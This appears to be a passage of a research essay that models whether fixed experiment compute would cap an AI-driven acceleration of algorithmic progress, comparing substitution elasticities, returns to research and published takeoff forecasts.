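Anthropic's growing use of its own Claude models is already a rough natural experiment. Cunningham and colleagues cite company figures showing that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In a survey for the release of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff estimated that using Claude made them about four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. Technical workers in METR's survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

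Under most of the estimates, these gains would not double Anthropic's pace of progress at any sigma, so the lack of a doubling would not by itself show that compute was holding progress back. The next table assumes that compute is fixed and has a weight of 0.59, the lowest value consistent with Anthropic's estimated spending in 2025. The middle row uses the 2.8-fold productivity gain that METR calculated for an eightfold rise in code output.

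| Increase in research labour | Pace at sigma 0.5 | Pace at sigma 1 | Pace with perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 1.13 | 1.15 | 1.16 |
| 2.8 times | 1.36 | 1.53 | 1.74 |
| 4 times | 1.44 | 1.77 | 2.23 |

The pace of research would double only with the highest productivity estimate and near-perfect substitution. A higher compute weight would make every gain smaller. Uncertainty about productivity matters more here than uncertainty about sigma. If AI made Anthropic's research 1.4 times as fast, that could reflect a sigma of 0.5 and a 3.3-fold increase in labour, or a sigma of 1 and a 2.3-fold increase.

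Incomplete automation could explain a small speed-up just as well as scarce compute could. In METR's simpler model, if AI does half of the work, research labour can at most double, however many copies the company runs, because people cannot keep up with the AI. This explanation may matter less as AI takes over more of researchers' judgement. In a comparison that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Claude Mythos Preview made better AI research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

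Delay is another possible explanation. A better algorithm improves a released model only after researchers have tested it and used it in a training run, so the productivity gains of spring 2026 would mostly affect later models. Even without that delay, algorithms depend on research done over the whole period. If labour had grown steadily to four times its initial level, its average over the period would have been only 2.2 times that level.

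Anthropic could help distinguish these explanations by publishing how long planned experiments wait for chips and how long finished ones wait for someone to review them. Growing waits for chips would suggest that compute is the bottleneck, while growing waits for review would suggest that the bottleneck is work AI can't yet do.

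## AI takeoff when compute is fixed

The labour limit applies to a laboratory whose algorithms stay the same. In a takeoff, algorithms improve, which lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who improve the algorithms further. But new improvements usually get harder to find. When experiment compute is fixed, sigma determines how much the extra labour can offset this difficulty.

### The equation for algorithmic progress

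Whitfill and Wu describe progress with an equation from growth economics:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and F is research effort. Theta (θ) is a constant that sets the units, and lambda (λ) is below 1 if larger research programmes duplicate work. Phi (φ) measures how past progress affects new research. At a phi of 0, a year of research at constant effort adds the same absolute amount to A, however good the algorithms already are. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

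growth rate of A = θ × A^(φ − 1) × F^λ

If phi is below 1, this rate falls as A rises, unless research effort grows enough to make up for it.

Whitfill and Wu then suppose that an AI system can fully replace a human researcher. If a laboratory uses M units of compute to run AI researchers, and each copy needs c units with today's algorithms, research labour is

L = H + A × M/c

where H is human labour and A equals 1 today. Algorithms that are twice as efficient double the number of copies. Whitfill and Wu hold human labour and all compute constant, so only A changes. Once AI researchers greatly outnumber people, labour is proportional to A.

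This assumes that algorithms which reduce the compute needed to train a model also reduce the compute needed to run it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) treats the two separately, because only the reduction in compute needed to run a model determines how many AI researchers a laboratory can run. The paper collects similar estimates for both. The compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance fell about 3.2-fold a year for running models and 2.7-fold a year for pretraining, although the 90% interval for running models is 1.5 to 6.8.

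### When growth becomes explosive

Whitfill and Wu use "explosive growth" to mean that the percentage growth rate of A keeps rising without bound. If we replace F in the equation with the value it approaches as A becomes large, progress follows dA/dt ∝ A^p. If p is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls over time. If p is 1, growth is exponential. If p is above 1, growth is explosive, and A would become infinite within a finite time.

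| Sigma | Research effort at large A | Exponent p | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | constant, at the labour limit | φ | φ > 1 |
| 1 | proportional to A^(1 − a) | φ + (1 − a)λ | φ + (1 − a)λ > 1 |
| Above 1 | proportional to A | φ + λ | φ + λ > 1 |

If sigma is below 1, extra AI labour eventually adds nothing to research effort, so lambda drops out of the condition. If sigma is 1, research effort rises with labour, but less than proportionally. If sigma is above 1, fixed compute's contribution becomes negligible and research effort rises in proportion to labour.

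The conditions are easier to compare with data when written in terms of the return to research, λ/(1 − φ). When φ is below 1, explosive growth requires a return above 1 if σ is above 1, and a return above 1/(1 − a) if σ is exactly 1, where a is the weight on compute. If σ is below 1, no return is high enough. When σ is 1, the threshold is 2 if labour and compute have equal weights, and 2.8 if the compute weight is 0.64, OpenAI's estimated compute share for 2025.

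A phi above 1 is a very demanding condition. Each improvement would have to make the next percentage gain easier to find, so even a human team of constant size, with a constant number of chips, would produce an explosion without any AI labour. Whitfill and Wu think this is possible but fairly implausible.

The record of AI research also suggests that φ is below 1. For A to grow at a constant rate, λ times the growth rate of research effort must equal (1 − φ) times the growth rate of A. Research effort has been growing, so if progress has been steady, 1 − φ must be positive. If effort and efficiency both triple each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, then 1 − φ equals λ. In that case, φ would be 0 if there were no duplicated work (λ = 1) and 0.5 if λ were 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues add that estimates of φ for industries from agriculture to semiconductors are well below 1.

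The same conditions apply if the relevant input is near-frontier experiments rather than raw compute, because the number of these experiments is also fixed in this scenario. Whitfill and Wu's two versions therefore lead to different forecasts only because their estimates of sigma differ so much.

The conditions in the table don't imply that A would literally become infinite. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that improvement happens in rounds, since a laboratory has to build and test a better system before that system can contribute to the next one. If every round takes at least a day, only a finite number fit into a year, so A stays finite. A continuous model in which dA/dt equals A² reaches infinity in a finite time, but with rounds of fixed length the same rule gives doubly exponential growth, which is still extremely fast. The conditions are therefore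 best read as conditions for progress to keep accelerating until rounds can't get any shorter or algorithms approach a physical limit.

### A worked example

Suppose that phi is 0, lambda is 1 and the weights are equal, so the return to research is 1. AI systems do all the research labour, starting from today's level, so L equals A. With compute fixed and a sigma of 0.5, research effort is 1/(0.5 + 0.5/A), and setting theta to 1 gives

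dA/dt = 2A/(1 + A)

The time needed to reach a given level of A is the integral of 1 divided by this speed, which works out as

t = (A − 1 + ln A)/2

One unit of time is how long algorithms would take to become twice as efficient with today's labour and compute. If efficiency is now tripling every year, one unit is about 11 months.

| Assumption | Speed of progress, dA/dt | Time to a tenfold gain | Time to a hundredfold gain |
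|---|---|---|---|
| Labour fixed at today's level | 1 | 9.0 | 99 |
| Sigma 0.5 | 2A/(1 + A) | 5.7 | 52 |
| Sigma 0.83 | 32/(1 + A^−0.2)^5 | 4.6 | 24 |
| Sigma 1 | √A | 4.3 | 18 |
| Perfect substitutes | (1 + A)/2 | 3.4 | 7.8 |
| Labour is the only input | A | 2.3 | 4.6 |

At a sigma of 0.5, the feedback loop reduces the time to a tenfold gain from 9 units to 5.7, and the time to a hundredfold gain from 99 units to 52. Research effort can at most double, so the loop can at most halve these times, and the hundredfold case is close to that limit.

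Growth becomes almost linear along this path. As A rises, 2A/(1 + A) approaches 2, so efficiency increases by about two units per unit of time. Efficiency takes 5.3 units of time to go from 10 to 20 and 50 to go from 100 to 200, so each doubling takes roughly twice as long as the one before. Growth is linear only because phi is 0. With a phi of 0.5, efficiency would eventually grow with the square of time, but its percentage growth would still decline towards zero.

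Making AI researchers more capable as well as more numerous hardly changes the result. If labour grew with the square of algorithmic efficiency, a tenfold efficiency gain would take 5.0 units of time instead of 5.7. Labour is already abundant for most of that period, so adding more saves little time.

With a return to research of 1 and no initial jump in labour, a takeoff on fixed compute would be slower than current progress. If efficiency now triples every year, it rises tenfold in 2.1 years and a hundredfold in 4.2 years. In the example, a tenfold gain takes about 5.1 years at a sigma of 0.5 and 3.9 years at a sigma of 1. Progress is slower in the example because laboratories get no new chips, while the current trend depends on them buying more every year. Even if labour were the only input, a laboratory would only match the current trend.

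### Why progress could still speed up for a while

The example starts with AI systems supplying as much labour as people do today. Automation could instead cause a sudden jump in labour if a new model could do a researcher's whole job and the laboratory could run millions of copies at once.

Suppose unlimited labour arrived overnight and the labour limit were 2. The pace of research would double immediately, and algorithms would become twice as efficient in about five and a half months instead of 11. With a return to research of 1, the growth rate would then be back to today's level and would keep falling.

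With a limit of 32, the same burst would make algorithms 32 times as efficient in less than 11 months, compared with a 2.6-fold gain on the current trend. Progress would then slow in the same way. A sigma below 1 therefore rules out an acceleration that continues indefinitely, but not several years' worth of progress in one year. The burst is too small for that at a sigma of 0.5, but it might be large enough at 0.83.

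A sudden influx of labour differs from an acceleration that sustains itself. Growth accelerates on its own only if the return to research, multiplied by the percentage gain in research effort from a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency, exceeds 1. That gain in effort is small at first, because people still do most of the work and better algorithms don't add more people. If sigma is below 1, the gain is also small later, because labour is abundant and compute limits progress, so it is largest somewhere in between.

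The table below shows the largest effects when the weights are equal and human labour and compute are fixed at today's levels. The last column is the inverse of the middle one.

| Sigma | Largest gain in research effort from 1% better algorithms | Return to research needed for acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17% | 5.8 |
| 0.83 | 0.35% | 2.9 |
| 1 | 0.50% | 2 |
| Perfect substitutes | 1.00% | 1 |

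At a sigma of 0.5, the effect is largest when AI systems supply 1.4 times as much labour as people, and at 0.83, when they supply about eight times as much. With a sigma of 1 or with perfect substitutes, the effect approaches the value in the table but never reaches it.

Tadepalli finds that published estimates of the return to software research all have central values between 0.8 and 4. At a sigma of 0.5, none of these values would be high enough for even a brief self-sustaining acceleration. At 0.83, only those near the top of the range would be, and the acceleration would end as labour became more abundant.

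Acceleration can also be temporary for reasons unrelated to sigma. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be much better at improving some parts of model training than others, which would cause "growth spurts". Suppose that training consists of two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can speed up only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any compute, training would be only twice as efficient. Some methods also have a natural limit. If the low-level code that runs on the chips already achieves 50% of its possible efficiency, that efficiency can at most double.

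Training compute could be another obstacle. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress has been faster for large training runs (about 2.5-fold a year) than for small ones (1.5-fold). Some of the gains may therefore have depended on growth in training compute, and progress might slow if that growth stopped. The evidence is ambiguous, though, because laboratories planning much larger training runs had little reason to look for algorithms suited to small ones.

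### What happens if compute keeps growing

AI companies are unlikely to stop buying chips during a takeoff. If experiment compute and the compute that runs AI researchers both grow, better algorithms make AI labour grow even faster, so labour per unit of experiment compute rises without limit. When sigma is below 1, research effort then approaches the maximum that unlimited labour could achieve with the available experiment compute. That maximum is proportional to experiment compute, so research effort eventually grows at the same rate as experiment compute. In the long run, algorithmic efficiency grows at that rate multiplied by the return to research.

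If compute triples every year and the return is 1, algorithmic efficiency also triples every year, which is the rate Cunningham and colleagues assume for recent years. In the long run, unlimited AI labour would replace the growth that used to come from hiring, without making progress any faster in percentage terms. If compute only doubled each year, efficiency would also only double, however many AI researchers there were.

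Abundant labour would still give a lasting lead over the old trend. With a labour limit of 2 and a return of 1, efficiency would end up at twice the trend, which is a lead of seven or eight months if efficiency grows threefold a year. With a limit of 32 and the same return, the lead would be a little over three years. A higher return would also lengthen the lead, because the eventual gain in efficiency equals the limit raised to the power of the return. With a limit of 2 and a return of 2, efficiency would end up at four times the trend.

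More capable AI could also raise a company's revenue, and the company could spend some of that revenue on compute and data. Cunningham and colleagues include this feedback in a larger model. If sigma is below 1, research effort can grow faster in the long run only if compute does. A lasting acceleration would therefore require chip purchases and depend on how quickly suppliers can build chips, data centres and power plants. Cunningham and colleagues expect these economic loops to be slower than the software loop.

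### Forecasts of a software-driven takeoff

In Forethought's report on automated AI research, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that feedback from AI to AI research could overcome diminishing returns without additional hardware. They assumed a rho of 0, which means a sigma of 1. In a later Forethought analysis of compute bottlenecks, Davidson preferred a range of −0.2 to 0 for rho and said that 0 was probably a bit too high. He still thought returns to software research were comfortably high enough for an intelligence explosion, unless compute imposed a hard limit.

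That confidence depends on how the compute weight is treated. Tadepalli reports that Eth and Davidson's estimates of the return run from 1 to 4. When sigma is 1, the return must be multiplied by labour's weight, 1 − a, before it is compared with 1. If labour and compute have equal weights, the range becomes 0.5 to 2, which spans 1, so either outcome is possible.

With a compute weight of two-thirds, the correction divides the estimated returns by three. Tadepalli lists central estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for computer vision, both apparently high enough for an explosion. The correction lowers these to 0.63 and 0.42, and lowers the top of the range for language models from 3.21 to 1.07. Ho and Whitfill made the same correction and found that it put all their central estimates below 1. At a sigma of 1, the outcome depends heavily on the compute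 weight, which nobody has measured directly. One forecaster has guessed that researchers would be 2.5 times slower with a tenth of the compute, which implies a weight of 0.4 and a corrected return for language models of 1.13, back above 1.

Davidson thinks compute could well hold back progress after efficiency has improved by a few orders of magnitude, but probably not in the early stages. He defines a software intelligence explosion as a gain of at least 100,000-fold in effective training compute in less than a year without more hardware, and gives it a 10 to 40% chance despite compute bottlenecks.

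This definition is hard to reconcile with the lower end of his range for rho. At a rho of −0.2 with equal weights, progress could be at most 32 times as fast as today. If unlimited labour arrived at once, no work were duplicated, and algorithmic efficiency had been growing threefold a year, the return to research would have to be about 6 to produce a 100,000-fold gain in one year. At a rho of −0.1, where the limit is 1,024, a return of 1.8 would be enough, but only with a practically unlimited supply of labour. Davidson's estimate therefore makes most sense if sigma is very close to 1 or above it, or if superintelligent researchers can learn far more from each experiment than people do.

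Experts are no more confident of a much milder acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey from August 2025, in which the median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%, that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029. Effective compute also grows with hardware, so if training compute continued to grow four- to fivefold a year, algorithms would have to improve five to six times as fast as now for growth to triple. With equal weights on labour and compute, and without faster growth in chips, this would require a sigma above roughly 0.7 even with unlimited labour, so it would be impossible at 0.5.

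Tadepalli's calibration is more recent and gives higher odds, but it leaves out experiment compute. In that model, an explosion requires AI to improve quickly enough in two ways, by becoming able to do new research tasks and by becoming cheaper to run. The return on each has to exceed 1. The estimates are 3.45 for new tasks (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for cheaper AI (0.45 to 2.52). Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of simulations, though Tadepalli cautions that this is not the probability of an explosion. The model has a sigma, set to 0.61, but it measures substitution between research tasks, some done by people and others by AI.

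Accounting for experiment compute would lower these odds considerably. With a sigma of 1 and a compute weight of 0.64, the return would fall from 1.07 to 0.39 (1.07 × 0.36), and the top of its interval would fall to 0.91. With equal weights, the return would be 0.54, though the top of the interval would remain above 1. If sigma between labour and experiment compute is below 1, an explosion is impossible in the long run even if both of Tadepalli's conditions hold. The 49% is therefore better evidence about whether AI can supply enough research labour than about whether that labour would cause a takeoff.

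### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues made a different kind of estimate in September 2026. They didn't try to determine whether growth eventually explodes, but whether the feedback loop is strong enough now to accelerate progress without any growth in other inputs. Their condition multiplies the strengths of the loop's three parts:

(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1

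They set the return to research at 1. For the last part, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points. They infer this from how scores rise with training compute, assuming that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. With compounding, an efficiency gain of about 17% raises the score by one point. The loop sustains itself only if that point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

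One estimate of the actual effect uses the 16-point rise from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8. Evidence from early 2025, when the older model came out, did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive, while Anthropic's staff more recently estimated a fourfold gain. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point. On these figures, the loop has less than 60% of the strength it needs to reach the threshold, which would have required research effort to rise almost twelvefold.

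The 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues doubt the fourfold estimate, and they also note that research effort rises by less than researchers' productivity because labour is only one input to that effort. With a compute weight of 0.59, a fourfold increase in labour raises research effort by only 3.6% per point at a sigma of 1, and by 2.3% per point at a sigma of 0.5.

The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they cite an estimate of tenfold growth for the entire process of building a model. If research effort still triples each year, the return to research would be 2.1 instead of 1, and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point. The 9% estimate would then be above the threshold, but the lower figures of 2.3% and 3.6% would still be below it. The conclusion that the loop is too weak therefore depends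 less on the threshold when experiment compute is taken into account.

In a note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They do not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The effect of each point has probably been rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. An average over 16 points may therefore understate the effect of the latest point.

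How long that increase can continue depends on sigma. If each new point on the index raised research effort by the 15% needed for a self-sustaining acceleration, effort would reach the labour limit after four or five points at a sigma of 0.5 with equal weights. At a sigma of 0.83, it would take about 22 points, and at a sigma of 1 or more there would be no limit.

The effect of each point would shrink well before research effort reached the limit. Cunningham and colleagues show that, if laboratories minimise costs, one more point raises research effort by a percentage equal to AI labour's share of research spending multiplied by γ, the exponent on AI capability. Even with a γ of 0.3, the highest value that older estimates imply, AI labour would have to account for more than half of research spending to meet the 15% threshold. At a sigma of 0.5, with equal weights and human labour and experiment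 compute at today's levels, that share never exceeds about 17%, so one more point would raise research effort by at most 5% with a γ of 0.3.

This result depends on γ, which could be much higher for recent models than for those in the older estimates. But a higher γ would also make labour abundant sooner, after which AI labour's share of spending would fall. A laboratory could watch for this by tracking how much each new model adds to its research effort. A sigma of 0.5 would become hard to defend if the gain per point kept rising while AI systems grew to supply many times as much labour as the human staff and experiment compute grew little.

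## How the limit could be raised or avoided

In the takeoff calculations so far, better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers but not more experiments. Davidson disputes this in his Forethought analysis, arguing that researchers need experiments rather than compute itself. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can train a model of a given capability with half the compute, so it can run twice as many experiments on models of that capability. A takeoff would then increase both inputs to research and raise the labour limit as it proceeded.

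### When experiments get cheaper

In an online discussion of Whitfill and Wu's results, a commenter put this objection into their equation for algorithmic progress, and they agreed that it changes the conditions for explosive growth. Suppose that AI systems do all the research labour. Once algorithms are A times as efficient as today's, the laboratory has A times as many AI researchers and can run A times as many experiments. Constant returns to scale mean that research effort is also A times as high:

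F(AK, AL) = A × F(K, L)

Progress is then proportional to A^φ × A^λ, so growth is explosive if φ + λ is above 1, which is equivalent to a return to research above 1. Sigma doesn't affect this condition because the ratio of labour to experiments never changes. With fixed compute and a sigma below 1, by contrast, explosive growth required a φ above 1. The labour limit still exists, but it rises as algorithms improve. At a sigma of 0.5 with equal weights, it is twice today's research effort with today's algorithms and 20 times today's effort with algorithms ten times as efficient.

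Experiments might get cheaper more slowly than AI researchers do. Let the number of experiments grow as A^η, with eta (η) between 0 and 1, while labour still grows as A:

F = [a(A^η K)^ρ + (1 − a)(AL)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

If sigma is below 1, rho is negative and both terms in the brackets shrink as A rises. The labour term shrinks faster, so eventually only the compute term matters, and research effort approaches a^(1/ρ) × A^η × K. Progress is then proportional to A^(φ + ηλ), and growth is explosive if φ + ηλ is above 1. When φ is below 1, this condition is equivalent to a return to research above 1/η. The table gives the return needed for explosive growth at several values of eta.

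| Eta | Sigma below 1 | Sigma 1, a = 0.5 | Sigma 1, a = 0.64 | Sigma above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none is enough | 2 | 2.8 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Even partial gains greatly shorten a takeoff. In the earlier example, with a sigma of 0.5, equal weights, a phi of 0 and a lambda of 1, a hundredfold improvement in algorithms took 52 units of time. It takes 11 if eta is 0.5 and 4.6 if eta is 1.

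The participants in the discussion saw no strong reason to expect an eta of exactly 1. Experiments mostly consist of training, whereas AI researchers run on inference, and algorithms for the two need not improve at the same rate. Tadepalli's figures give a rough estimate of eta. If the compute needed for experiments falls 2.7-fold a year, as it has for pretraining, and the compute needed to run AI researchers falls 3.2-fold, eta is ln 2.7/ln 3.2, or about 0.85. The inference figure is uncertain enough that eta could be anywhere from about 0.5 to well above 1.

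The same discussion gave conditions for a model where each of the two kinds of efficiency has its own phi. If sigma is below 1 and neither phi exceeds 1, both kinds of research need a return above 1, because the slower one eventually holds back the other. If sigma is above 1, a return above 1 in either is enough.

### Whether experiments must keep pace with the frontier

A sceptic can answer that low-compute experiments on older models are of little use, and that the number of near-frontier experiments is what matters. If training runs use as much compute as before, that number doesn't change however good the algorithms become, so eta is 0 and the original limit applies again.

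A laboratory could avoid the limit for a while by using each gain in efficiency to train equally capable models with less compute, rather than to train better ones. Experiments near the frontier would then need less compute too. After building up a huge AI workforce, the laboratory would return to full-sized training runs. The plan depends on algorithms developed in small runs still working well in large ones.

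One of Davidson's two replies to the near-frontier objection is that researchers might learn to extrapolate from experiments that use a smaller and smaller fraction of the laboratory's compute. In the formula, an eta of 0.5 requires that a hundredfold improvement in algorithms lets useful experiments shrink tenfold, for example from 1% of the largest run to 0.1%. Experiments could shrink like this for several orders of magnitude, but probably not forever, since below some size researchers could learn nothing about a frontier model from them.

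His other reply is that, if the objection were right, algorithmic progress should already have slowed, and it has not. Training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years. Cunningham and colleagues collected growth rates that support this premise. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, and the total stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. At those rates, the number of possible near-frontier experiments would fall by between a fifth and a third each year.

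A single company could still have kept its number of near-frontier experiments steady by taking a growing share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that final training took about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, which suggests that near-frontier experiments were not especially scarce there. If one run had used all of that tenth, the remaining compute would have been enough for up to 900 experiments at 1% of its size.

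Past progress is also weaker evidence than it looks, because research labour was growing at the same time. Suppose that over the past ten years labour rose a hundredfold while near-frontier experiments fell tenfold, and that the two inputs now have equal weights. At a sigma of 0.5, research effort would have risen about 50-fold, because labour was the scarce input for nearly all of that time. If both changes were repeated over the next ten years, research effort would fall to a fifth of today's level. An input can therefore shrink for a decade without slowing progress and then become a severe bottleneck.

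But the assumptions behind this defence of the near-frontier view also imply that doubling the number of experiments ten years ago would have raised research effort by only 0.05%. That is hard to believe, because the field already learned mostly by training models. Assuming a higher sigma, or a smaller fall in the number of experiments, would give a more plausible result.

The next few years may provide a better test. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, laboratories whose total compute grows more slowly could keep scaling training fivefold a year for another year or two by giving it a larger share of their chips. That would make experiment compute scarcer. If a laboratory with constant total compute raised the share used for final training from 10% to 20%, it could run less than half as many near-frontier experiments, because it would have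 less compute left for them and each would need twice as much. If progress continued at the same pace after such a shift, that would be evidence against the near-frontier view, provided labour had not grown enough to hide the effect.

### Algorithms that work better at scale

Whether researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, as Davidson hopes, depends on how algorithms behave as training runs grow. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) studied this for language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. An earlier estimate had put the gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. To find the sources of this gain, they changed one component of a small model at a time and measured how much more or less compute the model needed to reach the same performance.

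Most of the changes tested saved less than a factor of two individually, and all of them together saved less than a factor of ten. Even with published estimates for untested innovations added, the changes explained less than a hundredfold gain at small scale.

Gundlach and colleagues then compared how different designs improve with more compute. The Transformer, the design behind current language models, pulled further ahead of its predecessor, the LSTM, as training runs grew. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets, the researchers attribute a 352-fold gain to the switch from the LSTM to an early Transformer. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data adds a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes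 make up 88% of the gains the researchers could reconstruct.

The cheaper-experiments argument therefore has to account for algorithmic efficiency gains that vary with the scale of the run. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the full set of innovations may raise efficiency only about 20-fold in a run of 10^16 operations, compared with 3,360-fold at 2023 budgets. If AI researchers benefit from the larger gain and small experiments only from the smaller one, eta is ln 20/ln 3,360, or 0.37. The annual rates that Cunningham and colleagues take from the same research, 1.5-fold at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier, give an eta of 0.44. With a sigma below 1, explosive growth would then require a return to research of at least 2.3 to 2.7.

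That is above Ho and Whitfill's central estimate of 1.89 for language models but within their range. The estimates of the return are weak. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* points out that counts of papers miss ideas that reach AI laboratories from universities and other fields, and counts of the laboratories' own staff and compute leave out research done elsewhere.

The dependence on scale also raises doubts about how much past progress came from research. If a series of Transformers with one fixed improvement is trained with compute that grows about fourfold a year, their algorithmic efficiency rises by 63% a year relative to the LSTM, even though nobody has discovered anything new. It doesn't rise relative to an ordinary Transformer. If growing compute produced much of the measured progress, the return to research is lower than it appears.

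In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) build a forecasting model in which investment in compute drives algorithmic progress. This setup rules out an explosion driven by software alone, so the model is not independent evidence against one.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of compute and algorithmic efficiency. With 100 units of compute, raising efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it further has no effect until the laboratory gets more chips. They add that researchers with fixed compute might develop algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic groups already do. We can't tell from the historical record how many such algorithms exist, because the leading laboratories have had little reason to look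 for them.

### What small experiments can predict

Researchers don't always need large experiments to find gains that depend on scale. The largest models compared by Gundlach and colleagues had about 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards, yet the Transformer's growing advantage was already visible. This supports Davidson's argument, because researchers can in principle predict a large gain at the frontier by extrapolating from a series of small models, even when the gain at small scale is modest.

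The first rule for dividing compute between model size and data is an example of a small-scale result that did not extrapolate well. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) derived the rule from small models. It performed about as well as the later rule within the range tested, but the two diverged at larger scales. Later work traced the error partly to the size of the models, and laboratories that had followed the first rule would have wasted compute on much larger runs.

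Small experiments may be precise enough to identify a rare breakthrough but not to accumulate many small improvements, because larger gains can be recognised despite larger errors. A 2023 training run used about a million times as many operations as an experiment with 10^16 operations. Extrapolating over that range multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 120, and a 25% error in the advantage's growth rate would change the prediction to about 36 or 400. Researchers would adopt the Transformer in any of these cases. However, they could not use the same method to tell whether a minor change that saves 20% in a small run would help or hurt at the frontier, and most of the changes in the study were minor.

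These results are an uncertain guide to current research. The exact multiples depend on a long extrapolation, and better settings for the LSTM might have narrowed the gap. The study also covers innovations only up to 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning and the software that turns models into agents. Gundlach and colleagues themselves warn that some algorithms might perform worse in small runs and better in large ones, which would make them especially hard to find without a lot of compute.

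### Getting more from each experiment

Capable researchers can also get more research out of the same chips. To represent this, multiply compute in the CES formula by its productivity, B:

F = [a(BK)^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Doubling B has the same effect as doubling experiment compute, so it doubles the labour limit. Extra labour only brings research effort closer to that limit. Better use of compute is therefore most valuable when adding researchers no longer helps. At a sigma of 0.5 with equal weights, raising B to 5 multiplies research effort by 1.7 if labour stays at today's level, and by 3.7 if labour has already risen tenfold.

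Choosing better experiments is one way to raise B. *Pseudocode for the model*, the plan for a simulation of AI takeoff, starts with a pool of 10,000 possible experiments, each with a running time and an expected gain in algorithmic efficiency. It draws both from lognormal distributions, in which a few values are much larger than the rest. If the logarithm of the gain has a standard deviation of 1, the best tenth of the experiments account for 39% of the total gain. A laboratory that could run only a tenth of the experiments would then gain nearly four times as much by choosing perfectly as by choosing at random.

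Researchers can also stop bad experiments early, and the plan includes a separate factor for how efficiently they monitor runs. Suppose one experiment in ten succeeds and all would use the same amount of compute if they ran to the end. The table shows how much compute each success takes, counting a complete experiment as 1.

| Method | Compute per success | Productivity of compute |
|---|---|---|
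| Run everything to the end | 10 | 1 |
| Reject half the failures in advance | 5.5 | 1.8 |
| Stop failures a fifth of the way through | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Both | 1.9 | 5.3 |
| Never spend compute on a failure | 1 | 10 |

The two savings partly overlap, and together they can't raise productivity more than tenfold in this example, because the successful experiments still have to be run. If half of all experiments already succeeded, the maximum gain would be twofold. Larger gains would require smaller experiments, or experiments that each yield more information. How much superhuman researchers could gain from better judgement therefore depends partly on how often experiments now fail, which the laboratories could report.

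The most radical proposal is to replace experiments with thought. Davidson gives a toy example, which he credits to Ryan Greenblatt, of an unlimited number of AI researchers doing the arithmetic of a neural network in their heads. This shows that labour can in principle replace compute completely, so a CES function with a sigma below 1 must fail at some extreme. Davidson doesn't consider this practical, and if the researchers run on chips it would use more compute than it saved, because an AI model performs billions of operations to write down one step of a calculation that a chip could do directly. A more realistic version is to predict the results of experiments from earlier ones, which amounts to better selection of experiments.

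### Better researchers and more researchers

Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that a laboratory should run no AI researchers if their ideas are no better than those of the best people, because running them would take chips from experiments, which are what limits research. That conclusion is too strong unless labour and compute are almost perfect complements. As shown earlier, even at a sigma of 0.5 a laboratory would allocate up to about 17% of its research compute to AI researchers once each one needed little enough compute to run. But the article is right that better judgement can raise the limit, while running more AI researchers with ordinary judgement can't.

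The distinction between adding labour and making compute more productive is less sharp if a larger workforce also chooses better experiments. With a thousand times as many researchers, a laboratory could have hundreds of them review each proposed experiment. Suppose that B, the productivity of compute, grows as labour to the power 0.1, so that it doubles when labour increases a thousandfold. At a sigma of 0.5 with equal weights, research effort would then be 4 times today's instead of 2. With a million times the labour it would be 8 times today's, and it would keep growing without limit as labour increased.

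Even so, this would not be enough for an explosion, because the power of 0.1 takes the place of eta in the earlier condition, so the return to research would have to exceed 10. A slow rise in the productivity of compute can therefore remove the limit in theory without much affecting a takeoff.

### Whether one route is enough

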